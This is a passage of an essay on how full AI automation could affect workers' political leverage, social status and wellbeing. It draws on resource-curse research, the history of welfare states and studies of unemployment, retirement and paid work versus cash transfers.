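People can lose power in this way without any AI system rebelling. Firms and ministries replace people because rivals that do so perform better. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people remain rich but have less and less influence over what the economy produces and what the state does. In the worse one, they cannot obtain food or land even as the economy booms. Redistribution could weaken their position, because a state that supports its citizens instead of taxing them gains economic power over them.

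Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare AI to oil. In their view, powerful organisations look after ordinary people because those people earn them money or can threaten their hold on power. A government that sells oil has less need of an educated workforce. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect, since oil runs out and oil states still need human officials and soldiers. In 2022, taxes on companies provided 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average rich country, whereas oil provides about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. If other countries' revenues came to resemble those of oil states, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the intelligence curse had begun. They also doubt that a preference for human teachers would save teachers' jobs, because a government that gained nothing from educated citizens might stop paying for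 schools.

The power to withhold something vital might pass from workers to the owners of AI. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, suggests that a few companies could cut off a country's access to critical systems, which would be equivalent to a national strike. He also argues that elites who no longer depended on other classes would have no incentive to support a basic income. He presents this outcome as unlikely but catastrophic.

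Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, asks how far institutions can outlast the balance of power that produced them. On what he calls the "thin veneer" view, welfare and democracy last only as long as people can strike or revolt. On the "deep utopia" view, people want to share and will once there is enough for everyone. Leicht takes a position between the two. He thinks laws and habits would keep payments going for some years after full automation, then decay as owners forgot why they were paying, and by then nobody could make them resume. He doubts that technology is heading for full automation, but thinks the question is worth settling because leading AI developers are planning for it.

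### What a strike could still do

The economy that makes and checks goods shows how suddenly workers could lose their leverage. With one worker and 100 machines, output is 1.98 when only the worker can check goods. If she strikes, output falls to zero and the owners receive nothing. Once machines can check goods too, a strike only reduces output from 50.5 to 50. The owners also save her wage of 0.5, so they are no worse off.

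Workers' leverage therefore need not decline gradually. The people who do the last essential tasks could stop the whole economy, which would make them more powerful than most workers are now, but there may be few of them. In the version with 100 people, only one of whom can check, if the other 99 all went on strike, output would fall by just half a per cent. Most people could lose the power to strike effectively well before full automation, and the checker, who earns nearly all of the income, might not want to strike on their behalf.

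Leicht argues that people would have little power as customers if their money came from transfers. Whoever funds the transfers could stop paying them and spend the money instead, so total sales would hardly change. Paying taxes out of a basic income would give people little power for the same reason. Someone who lives on dividends from her own shares is in a stronger position because her income doesn't depend on a yearly vote, although she still relies on courts to protect her property.

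### Governments that live on oil

Oil states are the closest existing example of governments that can fund themselves without taxing their citizens' work. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reviews the research and concludes that oil wealth helps authoritarian governments survive. He reports that no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico had successfully become democratic since 1960. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found that oil is associated with less democracy, though the strength of the association varies by region and with countries' institutions.

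*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) compares countries that produce at least $100 worth of oil per person a year with all others. After 1980, the others became democratic at more than twice the rate of the oil producers, or five times the rate when the threshold is $500. Between 1940 and 1980 there was almost no difference. Andersen and Ross attribute the change to the nationalisation of oil industries in the 1970s, which gave governments profits that foreign companies had previously kept.

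Some researchers dispute that oil hinders democracy. Haber and Menaldo found no sign of this effect in data going back to 1800, though Andersen and Ross point out that no country produced significant amounts of oil before 1918. In *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent also find no robust long-run effect on democracy, civil liberties or political rights.

If Andersen and Ross are right about the 1970s, the political danger comes less from oil itself than from who receives the income. This is a problem for proposals to put AI wealth into a public fund, because a government that controlled the fund might need its citizens' consent less. Keeping the machines privately owned would not solve this problem, since the government would then depend on a few very large taxpayers.

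There is much less evidence that oil destroys existing democracies. Ross finds the research divided, with some studies suggesting that oil makes democracies more stable. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, compared each of 12 countries, after its oil discoveries had peaked, with a weighted combination of countries that had been similar beforehand but had no such peak. The oil countries ended up on average 8 per cent less democratic than their comparisons, but India and Colombia, which were already highly democratic, did not change significantly.

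Norway is the usual example of a democracy that handled oil well. According to Drago and Laine, its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, and the country had a stable democracy and a capable, largely honest civil service before it found oil. *Resolving the automation paradox* warns that a falling labour share could threaten democracy if workers own little capital, and cites Norway as a counterexample. However, most Norwegians of working age have jobs, and about 70 per cent of the state's revenue comes from sources other than oil. Norway is good evidence that a strong democracy can share out a windfall, but it does little to show that the sharing would continue if the state needed nothing from its citizens.

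Some autocrats have shared oil money too. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were very poor in the 1970s and later received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's circle kept most of the money, and infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010.

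Eibl and Hertog argue that Oman's rulers used welfare to reduce support for a rebellion that aimed to overthrow them. They tested this idea on other countries. Where an organised mass movement seriously threatened the central government of an oil-rich country, secondary-school enrolment over the next 15 years was 15 percentage points higher than in comparable oil states without such a threat. Separatist movements had no such effect, and neither did threats to governments without oil. The result holds for left-wing movements but not for religious or fascist ones, though there were few of those. The threatened governments also became more repressive.

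These rulers shared wealth with people whose work they hardly needed, so labour is not the only source of leverage. But they did so because they feared overthrow, and Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones to remove that fear. Whether these technologies remove it depends on who controls the weapons. A state that automated its economy but kept human soldiers and police would still have to worry that they might disobey.

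### How people won votes and welfare

The historical case for the argument is mostly about how people gained rights. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly's view that states became more inclusive because they relied on their citizens for taxes and soldiers. Carvalho adds that the advanced economies built welfare states to prevent socialist revolutions.

In *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (2026), political scientist Andy Hall argues that the people affected generally have to win social contracts, because the powerful do not hand them down. Franklin Roosevelt's advisers designed the New Deal under pressure from sit-down strikes, the populist politician Huey Long and the Townsend movement, which demanded old-age pensions. Britain's post-war welfare state followed wartime mobilisation and the mass organisation of labour. Only some of this pressure came from withholding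 work. Long's supporters mattered because they could vote, and the Townsend movement campaigned for people who would not be working.

The history of the vote only loosely fits the argument that people gain political power when their labour is needed. The Chartists, a British working-class movement, petitioned Parliament to give all men the vote in 1839, 1842 and 1848. Parliament refused each time, although British industry depended on workers and a wave of strikes stopped many northern mills in 1842. Nearly all men, and many women, got the vote in 1918, after a war in which the state had badly needed both. But New Zealand had given women the vote in 1893 without any such emergency. American slaveholders depended completely on the people they enslaved, but used violence to keep them working instead of granting them rights. Being needed gives people power only if they can safely refuse to work,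 and even then the effect may take decades.

People defending an existing benefit also have political inertia on their side, unlike the Chartists, who sought new rights from a Parliament that wanted things to stay as they were. Eibl and Hertog note that welfare systems tend to last once they exist, partly because cuts give opponents something to rally against. Leicht observes that redistribution kept growing even as armies became smaller and more technological, and so needed fewer citizen soldiers. Both points are evidence against the strict version of the thin-veneer view, in which welfare tracks leverage closely, but they do not rule out a slow decline after leverage has gone.

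### People who already live without working

Pensioners, children and many disabled people live largely on what others produce. Rich democracies support them even though they could not exert much pressure by striking, which suggests that leverage through labour is not the only thing that protects people from destitution.

One reply is that the claims of pensioners and children depend on workers who expect to need the same help. This is plausible for pensions, because workers know they will grow old and pensions spare them from supporting their own parents. Pensioners also vote, and most of them paid into the system. Children cannot vote, but their parents can, and a state that needs future workers has its own reasons to educate them.

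Support for people who are disabled from birth and will never work is harder to explain as shared risk, because no adult taxpayer risks being born disabled. But any of them might have a disabled child, and many support such help because they think it right. Leicht argues that welfare still feels somewhat like a pool of shared risk, because most people work and can imagine themselves in one another's place. Under full automation, the owners who paid for everyone else would never expect to need the payments themselves. He cites America's cuts to foreign aid as a sign of what could follow, since the aid involved small sums and its reported benefits were large.

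Unlike recipients of foreign aid, who have no vote in the country that pays, citizens without work would have a vote. Most voters would be living on transfers, whereas disabled people today need the support of voters who are mostly not disabled. Where elections decide who gets what, the claims of citizens without work could therefore be more secure than those of disabled people now. The difficulty would be making owners comply, since they might move their capital abroad or use their wealth to influence which laws passed. Kulveit and colleagues also fear that elections could continue while AI systems wrote the laws and advised the politicians, so that voting changed little.

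### Leverage comes before the need for it

Workers have the most bargaining power while production still needs them, but at that stage most still have wages and little reason to bargain over a future without wages. Hall reports an April 2026 poll in which at most 1 per cent of Americans named AI as the most important issue. He predicts a real backlash if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and people clearly blame AI. He admits that this threshold is a guess, based on estimates that each extra point of unemployment lowers the vote share of the president's party by about one point. A two-point rise before the 2028 election could therefore lower the Republicans' share by about two points, which would have been enough to defeat Donald Trump in 2024.

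Even then, the people with a grievance may lack leverage. In the extreme scenario for 2030 described earlier, office workers lose their jobs, while electricians and builders, whose strikes would be disruptive, enjoy rapidly rising pay. Hall gives some reason to expect the two groups to act together anyway, citing research in which voters judge the economy by how their neighbours and people like them are doing. An electrician might therefore vote for redistribution because her brother has lost his office job.

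Whatever workers win also has to outlast their leverage. If owners care only about money, they keep a promise as long as

cost of breaking the promise > cost of keeping it

Suppose owners promise to pay everyone else a total of £20 billion a year once machines do all the work. If they announced during the transition that they would not pay, a general strike might cost them £100 billion, so they keep the promise. After full automation a strike costs them nothing, and they gain £20 billion a year by stopping the payments, unless courts, voters or the police can make stopping expensive. Economists call this a problem of credible commitment. Hall refers to work by Douglass North and Barry Weingast on the usual remedy, which is to use calm times to build institutions that will bind people later.

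This is a reason to settle ownership during the transition instead of relying on promises of future payments. A benefit can shrink through neglect, for example if nobody raises it as the economy grows, whereas a shareholder keeps a share until somebody takes it away. An owner who wanted the state to seize small shareholdings would also be weakening the law that protected his own. But ownership is not a complete answer. Leicht asks what would stop those in power from dispossessing people who had property but no other leverage. Kulveit and colleagues mention the English landed aristocracy, which started the Industrial Revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs.

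Constitutional rights, elections and courts could help to protect that property. Masi and Ricciuti's findings favour strengthening such institutions before the windfall arrives, since the countries that avoided harm were mostly already democratic. A constitution could also reserve certain posts in the army, the police and the courts for people, even when machines could fill them, so that an illegal order would need human cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues regard such limits as stopgaps. The more a limit reduces output or military strength, the greater the temptation to evade it, and a country that adopted one alone could fall behind its rivals. Drago and Laine also doubt that institutions would be stable on their own, and want developers to build technology that keeps ordinary people economically useful. Such technology might prolong the transition, but it offers no protection once machines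 can do everything.

Hall disagrees with writing the new social contract now, which *Forging a New AGI Social Contract* urges. He is mainly addressing proposals from AI companies, which he likens to one side's settlement offer before the negotiation has begun. He argues that the public has not decided what it wants and that nobody knows whether mass job losses are coming. He instead wants the companies to publish data on how AI is affecting work, researchers to test policies in advance, and profit-sharing commitments that take effect only if unemployment reaches a set level.

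He is probably right that a bargain will last longer if the people affected have fought for it. But his approach relies on the public becoming angry while it still has power. If automation took decades, there would be time for that, as there was after the Industrial Revolution, when political adjustment took most of a century. In Korinek and Suh's five-year scenario, wages collapse after about three years, leaving time for perhaps one national election. There are signs that the public may make demands before mass unemployment arrives. Hall wrote in May 2026 that no bill in Congress or the state legislatures yet addressed job losses on that scale. A month later Senator Sanders introduced his bill for a public stake in the largest AI companies, and most Americans supported the idea.

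Voters can also bargain over whether full automation happens at all. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. People who saw they were losing influence could interrupt that progress, for instance by blocking data centres, which some American politicians already want to do. Hall considers such bans bad policy, but the possibility of a ban gives companies a reason to offer the public a share early.

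If a law transfers ownership automatically, it should take effect early, for example after a modest fall in employment. People could then defend the transfer with strikes as well as votes. A law that waited until labour's share of income was close to zero would take effect when owners had the most to gain from repealing it and little reason to fear strikes.

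## Social status without occupations

A job gives people status, or standing in the eyes of others, as well as pay and the power to strike. Status is separate from income, since a village priest can be poor but admired. It is also separate from purpose, since a woman who spends her days restoring an old boat may find the work worthwhile even if nobody else cares about it.

Status includes rank, meaning who stands above whom, and acceptance, meaning whether others treat someone as a full member of society. The residents of a town can all accept one another, but only one of them can be its best violinist. Full automation could remove a common reason for looking down on people, since nobody would expect anyone else to have a job, but people would still compete for rank.

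### Goods that growth cannot multiply

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, Keynes divided human needs into absolute ones, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative ones, which people feel only if satisfying them lifts them above others. He thought growth could soon satisfy the absolute needs, but that the relative ones might be insatiable because the level a person has to beat rises as everyone gets richer.

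In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch called goods positional if their value depends on how one person's share compares with other people's. Examples are a senior post, a secluded beach or a degree that employers use to rank applicants. Suppose a town has 100 families and ten houses that overlook the sea, which go to the highest bidders. If machines make every family ten times richer, the same ten families get the sea views and pay ten times as much. Machines could build better houses for the other 90 families, but they could not give all 100 families one of the ten best houses in town.

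### Relative wants and the fifteen-hour week

Relative wants, or desires to have more than other people, could explain why the fifteen-hour week Keynes predicted never came. Suppose a town has ten houses by the sea. If every family halved its working hours, the same ten families would still get those houses, but a family that halved its hours alone would fall behind. So all the families might keep working long hours even if they would all prefer shorter ones.

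American history only partly supports this explanation. The wish to outdo others is presumably very old, so it can't by itself explain why the working week shrank until the mid-1940s and then stopped shrinking.

A simpler explanation for the past fifty years is that few ordinary workers could have chosen a fifteen-hour week without becoming much poorer. According to Stella (2026), in *Why Are We Still Working This Hard?*, a blog essay based on national accounts, American output per person in 2024 was 7.8 times its 1930 level, close to the top of Keynes's range. Sixteen hours of work in American business now produce what forty did in 1973. But an hour of ordinary workers' pay buys only 19 per cent more than it did then, excluding housing, so they need to work about 34 hours to buy what forty hours' pay bought in 1973. Stella attributes about a fifth of the gap between output and pay to the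 owners of capital, and about two-fifths to pay rising faster at the top.

That does not account for the years before 1973. Ordinary hourly pay rose by 66 per cent between 1950 and 1973, so by 1973 a worker could have kept a 1950 living standard by working 24 hours a week. Yet the working week hardly changed. Relative wants would explain this, but so would a wish for the cars and televisions that workers could now afford, or a shortage of employers offering 24-hour jobs. Relative wants probably helped keep hours up, but nobody can tell from these figures by how much.

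Under full automation, most income would come from capital, so working longer hours would do little to raise anyone's social status. A family that wanted a house by the sea would need to own more capital than its neighbours.

### Being out of work among people with jobs

During the transition, only some people have jobs. If 90 of the 100 adults in a village work, the other ten have to explain why they don't, and their neighbours may decide that they are lazy or incapable. Under full automation, nobody would have to explain being without a job, because nobody would have one. The best evidence that this difference matters comes from people who go from unemployment into retirement, because retirement changes little except what others expect of them.

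Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2011), in *Changing Identity*, use an economic model of identity in which

satisfaction = value of goods and free time + value of meeting the expectations of one's group

People expect adults of working age to have jobs, but they don't expect it of pensioners. Someone who moves from unemployment into retirement has about as much money and free time as before, so a sharp rise in their life satisfaction would have to come from no longer being expected to work.

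Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb tested this with a German survey that followed the same people from 1984 to 2009 and asked them to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10. Among 696 people who had been unemployed for at least two years, the average rose from 6.12 just before retirement to 6.47 just after it, while their income rose by about 6 per cent. Among 2,115 people who retired from jobs, the average stayed at about 7.2. Unemployed men gained 0.3 to 0.4 points more than similar men who retired from jobs, after adjustment for changes in health, income and family. Women showed a clear gain only if they had also been unemployed earlier in life. The gain was larger among people who had no control over when they retired, which makes it less likely that people retired because they were already feeling better.

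After retiring, the unemployed were still about 0.7 points less satisfied than the others. Much of that gap existed before they became unemployed. Those of them who still had a job three years before retirement were already about a point less satisfied than people who worked until they retired. Hetschko and colleagues conclude that the norm to work is solely responsible for the lasting harm of unemployment. This goes too far, because a pension is also more secure than unemployment benefit, and pensioners no longer have to meet a job centre's requirements.

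That objection has less force against the results of *Why life gets better after age 50, for some* (van de Kraats, Galama and colleagues, 2022). The paper follows men in ten European countries who remained out of work, and drew no pension, after the earliest age at which they could have retired. Their own situation stayed much the same while more and more of their peers retired. The earliest retirement age differs between countries and generations, so the paper could compare men who had passed it with men of similar age who had not. Depression fell by 15 or 23 percentage points, depending on the comparison group, and more of the men began to describe themselves as retired.

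Employed men, disabled men, and women showed no such improvement. Women of these generations were less likely than men to have paid work, so other people probably expected it of them less. Wachtel reports a similar pattern in American data in *What happens when society stops expecting you to work?*, a University of Southern California news article. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, because the estimated fall in depression reaches 37 points after four or five years, but unemployed men had been only about 20 points more likely than employed men to be depressed at age 50.

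### Where unemployment is common or the norm is weak

If unemployment hurts people partly because others expect them to work, it should hurt less where fewer people hold that expectation. In *The Role of Social Work Norms in Job Searching and Subjective Well-Being*, Stutzer and Lalive (2003) measured this expectation using a 1997 Swiss referendum on cutting unemployment benefits by 1 to 3 per cent. Because the saving was so small, they took a vote for the cut largely as a sign of disapproval. Support for the cut was higher in cantons where the view that people who do not live off their own income are useless was more common. In communities where more voters wanted the cut, unemployed people were less satisfied with life and found work faster. The effect on finding work was weaker in larger communities, where neighbours know less about one another. Stutzer and Lalive accept that high unemployment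 may have weakened the norm in some places, which would make cause and effect harder to separate.

Evidence on places with high unemployment is more mixed. *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (Clark, 2003) found in seven years of British survey data that unemployed people, especially men, felt better when more people in their region or household were out of work. In Germany, Clark, Knabe and Rätzel found that high regional unemployment made all men less happy, but affected unemployed men less than employed men. They found no such difference among women.

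Oesch and Lipps, in *Does Unemployment Hurt Less if There is More of it Around?*, found that losing a job hurt as much where unemployment was high as where it was low, and that people did not get used to being unemployed with time or repetition. They studied 8,310 cases of Germans becoming unemployed between 1984 and 2010, in regions where the unemployment rate ranged from about 2 to 22 per cent, and a smaller number of Swiss cases.

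These results can conflict because high unemployment makes joblessness more normal but also makes the next job harder to find, and the two effects may cancel out. Retirement removes the worry about finding the next job, which may be why the retirement studies give clearer results. Full automation would remove that worry too, provided people had a secure income.

In *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026), a Google DeepMind review of research on people without jobs, Chan, Bales and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 29 studies in which unemployment did more harm in countries with a stronger norm to work. They expect this harm to persist if AI displaces some people and not others, and think it could ease if everyone stopped working. This is plausible, but nobody has observed a society in which everyone has stopped working. Even in the German regions with the highest unemployment, more than three-quarters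 of the workforce had jobs.

Rising unemployment can also make people temporarily harsher towards the unemployed. Swiss unemployment rose from 0.5 per cent in 1990 to 4.5 per cent in 1993. Before a referendum on cutting unemployment benefits, a former senior labour ministry official claimed that at least two-thirds of the unemployed were addicts or work-shy, and 49.2 per cent of voters then backed the cut. The middle of the transition may therefore be the worst time to be out of work, because there would be enough unemployed people to alarm taxpayers but too few to make unemployment seem normal.

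Retirees also differ from people who would never have a job. Many people see retirement as a reward for past work, as Chan and colleagues note, and a 25-year-old under full automation could not say she had earned her leisure. She might not need to if nobody else her age had earned it either. But if customer demand or the law kept jobs for half the population, the other half could still feel the stigma of not working. If only one person in a hundred had a job, having one would be a distinction, as playing chess for a living is now.

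### What would rank people instead

Leisured aristocracies show that idleness need not be shameful. Before the French Revolution, a nobleman could lose his privileges by keeping a shop. In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), the American economist Thorstein Veblen argued that the rich displayed their leisure to prove they did not have to work. Leisure would no longer set them apart in this way if nobody had to work.

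Aristocrats had wealth and free time, and they still ranked one another. At Versailles, a duchess could sit on a stool in the queen's presence while most other noblewomen stood. Birth determined much of this ranking, and it could do so again under full automation. The families that happened to own machines early might hold the position that landed families once held.

Keynes thought people praised money-making because it helped capital to accumulate. He expected them to stop once they no longer needed the accumulation, and to honour instead "the delightful people who are capable of taking direct enjoyment in things". But a group can keep its prestige without being useful in business, as the French nobility did for centuries. People also defer to those they depend on, so owners whose taxes paid for everyone else's income would hardly need to be admired to get deference.

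Some communities rank people by learning. Among strictly Orthodox Jews in Israel, many men study religious texts full time well into adulthood, supported by their wives' wages, donations and the state. An outstanding scholar has more prestige and better marriage prospects than a prosperous shopkeeper. So a man can have high standing without earning anything, if the people around him agree on what deserves respect. But this agreement rests on a shared faith, the ranking largely excludes women, and a man with no gift for study has little chance of rising in it.

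Machines would affect some of these rankings more than others. Chess players still admire their world champion although computers play better, and mastery of a religious text could keep its prestige in the same way. Admiration for service is more fragile, because it depends partly on the service being needed. Villagers who honour a volunteer lifeboat crew for saving lives might stop honouring it if drones rescued people faster and more safely. Admiration for those who care for relatives and friends is probably more secure, because people often want care from a particular person.

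### Many rankings or one

More rankings give more people a chance to do well. In a town of 1,000 people with a single ranking, ten are in the top 1 per cent. With 50 unrelated rankings that each included everyone, about 40 per cent of people would be in the top 1 per cent of at least one. Such success would bring less status, however, because attention is limited. If each person followed only five rankings, the best potter or fell runner would have an average audience of 100 instead of 1,000. Talents also overlap, so some people would do well in many rankings and others in none.

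These separate rankings would matter less if money could buy a high place in all of them. In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the political philosopher Michael Walzer calls a good dominant if the people who have it can use it to get everything else. Wealth came close to being dominant in imperial China. Examinations ranked men by learning, but rich families could best afford the years of study, and success led to office and more wealth. Class could also override skill. English cricket long separated amateur "gentlemen" from paid "players", and no professional regularly captained England in the twentieth century until Len Hutton in 1952.

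Full automation would weaken some of these advantages. Everyone would have time to practise, and machines could coach poor and rich children equally well. A large fortune would also be weaker evidence of its owner's ability if it came from inheritance or an early purchase of shares. But the rich could still buy the houses by the sea, sponsor the competitions and pay for publicity. And since nobody could get richer by working, families' wealth rankings might hardly change from one generation to the next.

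Whether wealth dominated social status would depend partly on how widely people shared ownership of the machines and partly on what money could buy. If everyone lived on similar dividends, differences in wealth would be too small to settle who got the best of everything, and skill, learning or kindness could count for more. If a few families owned the machines, potters and runners could still admire one another, but they might all need those families' favour to get a studio or a track. A government could limit this dependence by keeping beaches, sports grounds and concert halls public and allotting places in them by merit or by lot.

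People who ranked low in everything would still need acceptance. The norm that everyone should contribute could survive the end of jobs and come to apply to volunteering or study, and people who did neither would then be in the position of today's unemployed. An unconditional income paid to everyone would at least not single out the people who lived on it.

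## Purpose and wellbeing without paid work

People with a secure income and the acceptance of their neighbours would still need something to do. Many people now find purpose in their jobs. In a 2025 American poll that Chan and colleagues cite, 67 per cent of respondents said people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. The best evidence on whether they are right comes from people who have lived without paid work, or who could afford to. But all of them lived among people who worked, in economies that still needed human labour.

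### What a job provides besides pay

The classic study of life without work took place in Marienthal, an industrial village south of Vienna whose textile factory had closed about two years earlier. Marcus recounts in *Austria* that the Social Democratic leader Otto Bauer suggested the study to find out whether long unemployment made people apathetic or revolutionary. Researchers spent the winter of 1931–32 getting to know the village's 478 families, partly by handing out clothes and offering medical consultations.

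*Marienthal*, by Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, first published in German in 1933, described a village that had mostly given up. Library loans fell by 49 per cent between 1929 and 1931, although the library had stopped charging for them and had added books. The researchers watched the main street from behind a window and saw almost two-thirds of the men stop at least twice as they walked down it. Of 100 men, 88 were not wearing a watch. One man, asked to record his day hour by hour, wrote "In the meantime midday comes around" when he ran out of things to report before noon.

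The women had worked in the factory too, and had done their housework late into the night. Now housework filled the whole day, and they kept their sense of time. Yet most wanted to go back to the factory, and many said money was not the only reason. Their families needed them at home, but they missed the company and the wider life the factory had given them.

Marie Jahoda later proposed an explanation for such findings. She argued that, besides pay, a job provides five latent, or unintended, benefits: daily structure, social contact, status and identity, regular activity, and a share in aims larger than one's own. In her view, unemployment causes distress mainly because people lose these benefits.

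The psychologist David Fryer objected that lost income causes most of the harm, because people without money cannot plan their lives. Evidence from Marienthal partly supports this view. Families there lived on about a quarter of normal wages, and the poorer ones coped worse.

| Attitude of the family | Share of families | Monthly income per adult, counting a child as part of an adult |
|---|---|---|
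| Unbroken: orderly home, plans for the future | 23% | 34 schillings |
| Resigned: orderly home, no plans | 70% | 30 schillings |
| In despair: orderly home, no hope | 2% | 25 schillings |
| Apathetic: neglected home | 5% | 19 schillings |

The shares are rough estimates, and Paul Lazarsfeld later admitted that the team had sampled poorly and devised its categories by intuition. If Fryer was entirely right, a generous income would prevent most of the damage. An Australian study that Chan and colleagues cite tested both explanations on unemployed people. Financial strain predicted their wellbeing best. Status, time structure and shared purpose also predicted it, but social contact and regular activity did not. The study surveyed people only once, so it can't show whether losing structure caused their unhappiness or resulted from it. Still, it suggests that money would solve much of the problem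 but not all of it.

### Losing a job and leaving one

People who lose their jobs may already have been ill or unhappy, which makes it hard to tell what unemployment does to them. Factory closures largely avoid this problem because everyone loses their job at once. In a Danish study of closures, mortality was 79 per cent higher than normal in the year of the job loss and still 11 per cent higher 20 years later. Deaths at working age are rare, so if 3 in 1,000 people would otherwise have died that year, the increase means about 5 in 1,000. Denmark's benefits are generous, so poverty is unlikely to explain the whole increase. But a safety net does seem to help, since depression rose almost four times as much among Americans who lost their jobs through closures as among Europeans who did.

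Some research finds that unemployed people feel about as good from day to day as people with jobs, because they spend more time on things they enjoy. But they are much less satisfied with their lives as a whole. More pleasant hours therefore do not seem to be enough to make people satisfied with their lives, at least while their neighbours have jobs and expect them to work too.

Studies of job loss are a good guide to a transition that puts some people out of work suddenly and against their will, but a poor one for the lives of people born after full automation, who would never have planned their lives around a trade.

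Retirees do far better. More than 90 per cent of American retirees are satisfied with their lives. One study that followed people through retirement found that about 70 per cent hardly changed, about 25 per cent felt worse but then recovered, and about 5 per cent improved. It found no group that declined permanently, but it included only people who lived at least about eight years after retiring.

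Wellbeing falls among the 20 to 30 per cent of retirees who feel that ill health, a layoff or family duties forced them to retire, much as it does among the unemployed. The difference between them and other retirees remains after researchers adjust for health and income. A study of mothers also found that choice mattered more than employment itself. Mothers who stayed at home but wanted a job had lower wellbeing than those who worked because they needed the money but would rather have been at home.

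Full automation may harm people's wellbeing if they experience it as something done to them, because nobody can choose to keep a job that no longer exists. But being forced out of work might hurt less if nobody else kept a job either, and studies of retirement can't test this.

When people retire, they lose a little of their sense of purpose on average, although those who leave physically hard jobs with little freedom often gain some. Memory and other mental abilities also decline, and comparisons between countries with different retirement ages suggest that stopping work contributes to this.

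Volunteering seems to reduce these harms. Older people benefit from as little as one hour a week, gain little more from doing over two, and benefit most when they feel appreciated. Much of this evidence compares people who chose to volunteer with people who did not, so some of the volunteers may have been healthier to begin with. Food bank volunteers also do work that would otherwise go undone, but under full automation machines could do it.

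### People with money who keep working

In the American and Swedish studies that Chan and colleagues review, 85 to 89 per cent of lottery winners kept working. Many of the Swedish winners could not have retired comfortably, since their average prize was just under $400,000, which would yield about $20,000 a year at a 5 per cent return. But in one American study, the winners who kept working had won $5.2 million on average, enough for $260,000 a year. Many of them may have won much less than the average, but at least some clearly did not need their wages. Winners were more likely to keep working if work was central to their identity or their job was rewarding. Many of the Swedish winners took a few weeks of unpaid leave at a time or cut their hours.

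The lottery winners who kept their jobs are strong evidence that people work for more than money, but only weak evidence that people would miss work if nobody had a job. A winner who resigned would have spent her weekdays alone while her friends were at work, whereas under full automation her friends would be free too. The jobs that winners kept were also ones that employers wanted done, so we can't learn from these studies whether anyone would have stayed in a job that existed only to keep her busy.

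Citizens of the Gulf states come closer to that situation. Oil pays for much of what they consume, and foreigners do most of the work. In Qatar, migrants are about 94 per cent of the workforce, according to Barnett and colleagues. In 2001 most Gulf governments employed more than 60 per cent of working citizens, and the United Arab Emirates employed 90 per cent, often in jobs with light workloads. Public employees in Arab countries report being happier than private-sector employees, so a good working life may not require a demanding job. But state jobs also paid better and were more secure, and many of them, such as teaching, were plainly useful. The comparison also leaves out citizens with no job.

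Evidence from spouses who live on a partner's income shows the effects of financial dependence more than those of idleness. Women with their own earnings are more likely to leave an unhappy marriage, but no more likely to leave a happy one. Men who depend entirely on their wives' earnings are more distressed than men whose wives earn about as much as they do. When couples divorce after age 50, women's standard of living falls by 45 per cent on average and men's by 21 per cent. These findings support giving people an income that nobody can easily take away. They show little about how people would live if nobody needed them, because parents at home with small children are still needed throughout the day.

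### Paid work against equal cash

None of these groups allows a clean comparison between having a job and getting the money without one. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that made this comparison among Rohingya refugees from Myanmar in camps in Bangladesh, where the law bars them from formal employment. Only 11 per cent of participants had worked in the previous month, and 78 per cent showed signs of depression.

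The researchers randomly divided 745 adults into three groups. The first group got a part-time job for eight weeks, walking around their part of the camp four times a day and recording what their neighbours were doing. They earned $5.30 a week for about three days of work. The second group received $5.30 a week for answering a short survey, and the third received 60 cents a week for the same survey.

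Compared with the third group, the workers improved by 0.21 on an index of mental wellbeing, while people who received only the cash improved by 0.06, too little to distinguish from chance. Workers were also 10 percentage points less likely to be depressed, reported less illness and did better on tests of memory and arithmetic. When the job ended, the researchers offered the workers one more week. About 70 per cent were willing to work it unpaid, and 55 per cent preferred that to receiving $2.50 for answering a few questions. Their average savings were roughly $2.50.

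Hussam and colleagues then looked for the part of the job that helped. Giving some workers a calendar of their working days made no difference, people who had been idle for longest gained no more than others, and workers hardly socialised more than before. The clearest change was in how valuable people felt to their families. Men who had the job rated their value higher, while men who received only cash rated it lower than men in the comparison group. Women felt more valuable whether they received the job or only the cash.

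Since both groups received the same money, the men must have cared about how they got it. One explanation is that people need to contribute something. Another is that these men felt ashamed to take a handout because their community expected husbands to earn a living. Full automation would frustrate the need to contribute, but it could end the shame, because no husband would earn a living.

Hussam and colleagues warn against applying their results to other settings. Their participants were poor, displaced and had very little to do, and the job lasted only two months. J-PAL's *The Impact of Employment and Cash Transfers on Psychosocial Wellbeing in Bangladesh* reports that the researchers are now studying unpaid volunteering in the camps, which should help to separate the value of useful work from the value of earning. To learn about full automation, they would also have to test whether volunteering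 still helps people who have been told that a camera could do the job better.

### Achievement and games

Philosophers have asked which benefits of work would survive if machines did everything better. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), John Danaher argues that most jobs are bad for the people who do them and that we should welcome the end of work. But he worries about losing achievement, which means bringing about a worthwhile result through one's own skill and effort. A doctor who reads out a machine's diagnosis of a rare disease hasn't achieved what she would have by working it out herself, even though the patient is just as well off. Danaher expects the same loss in science and other unpaid efforts to improve the world.

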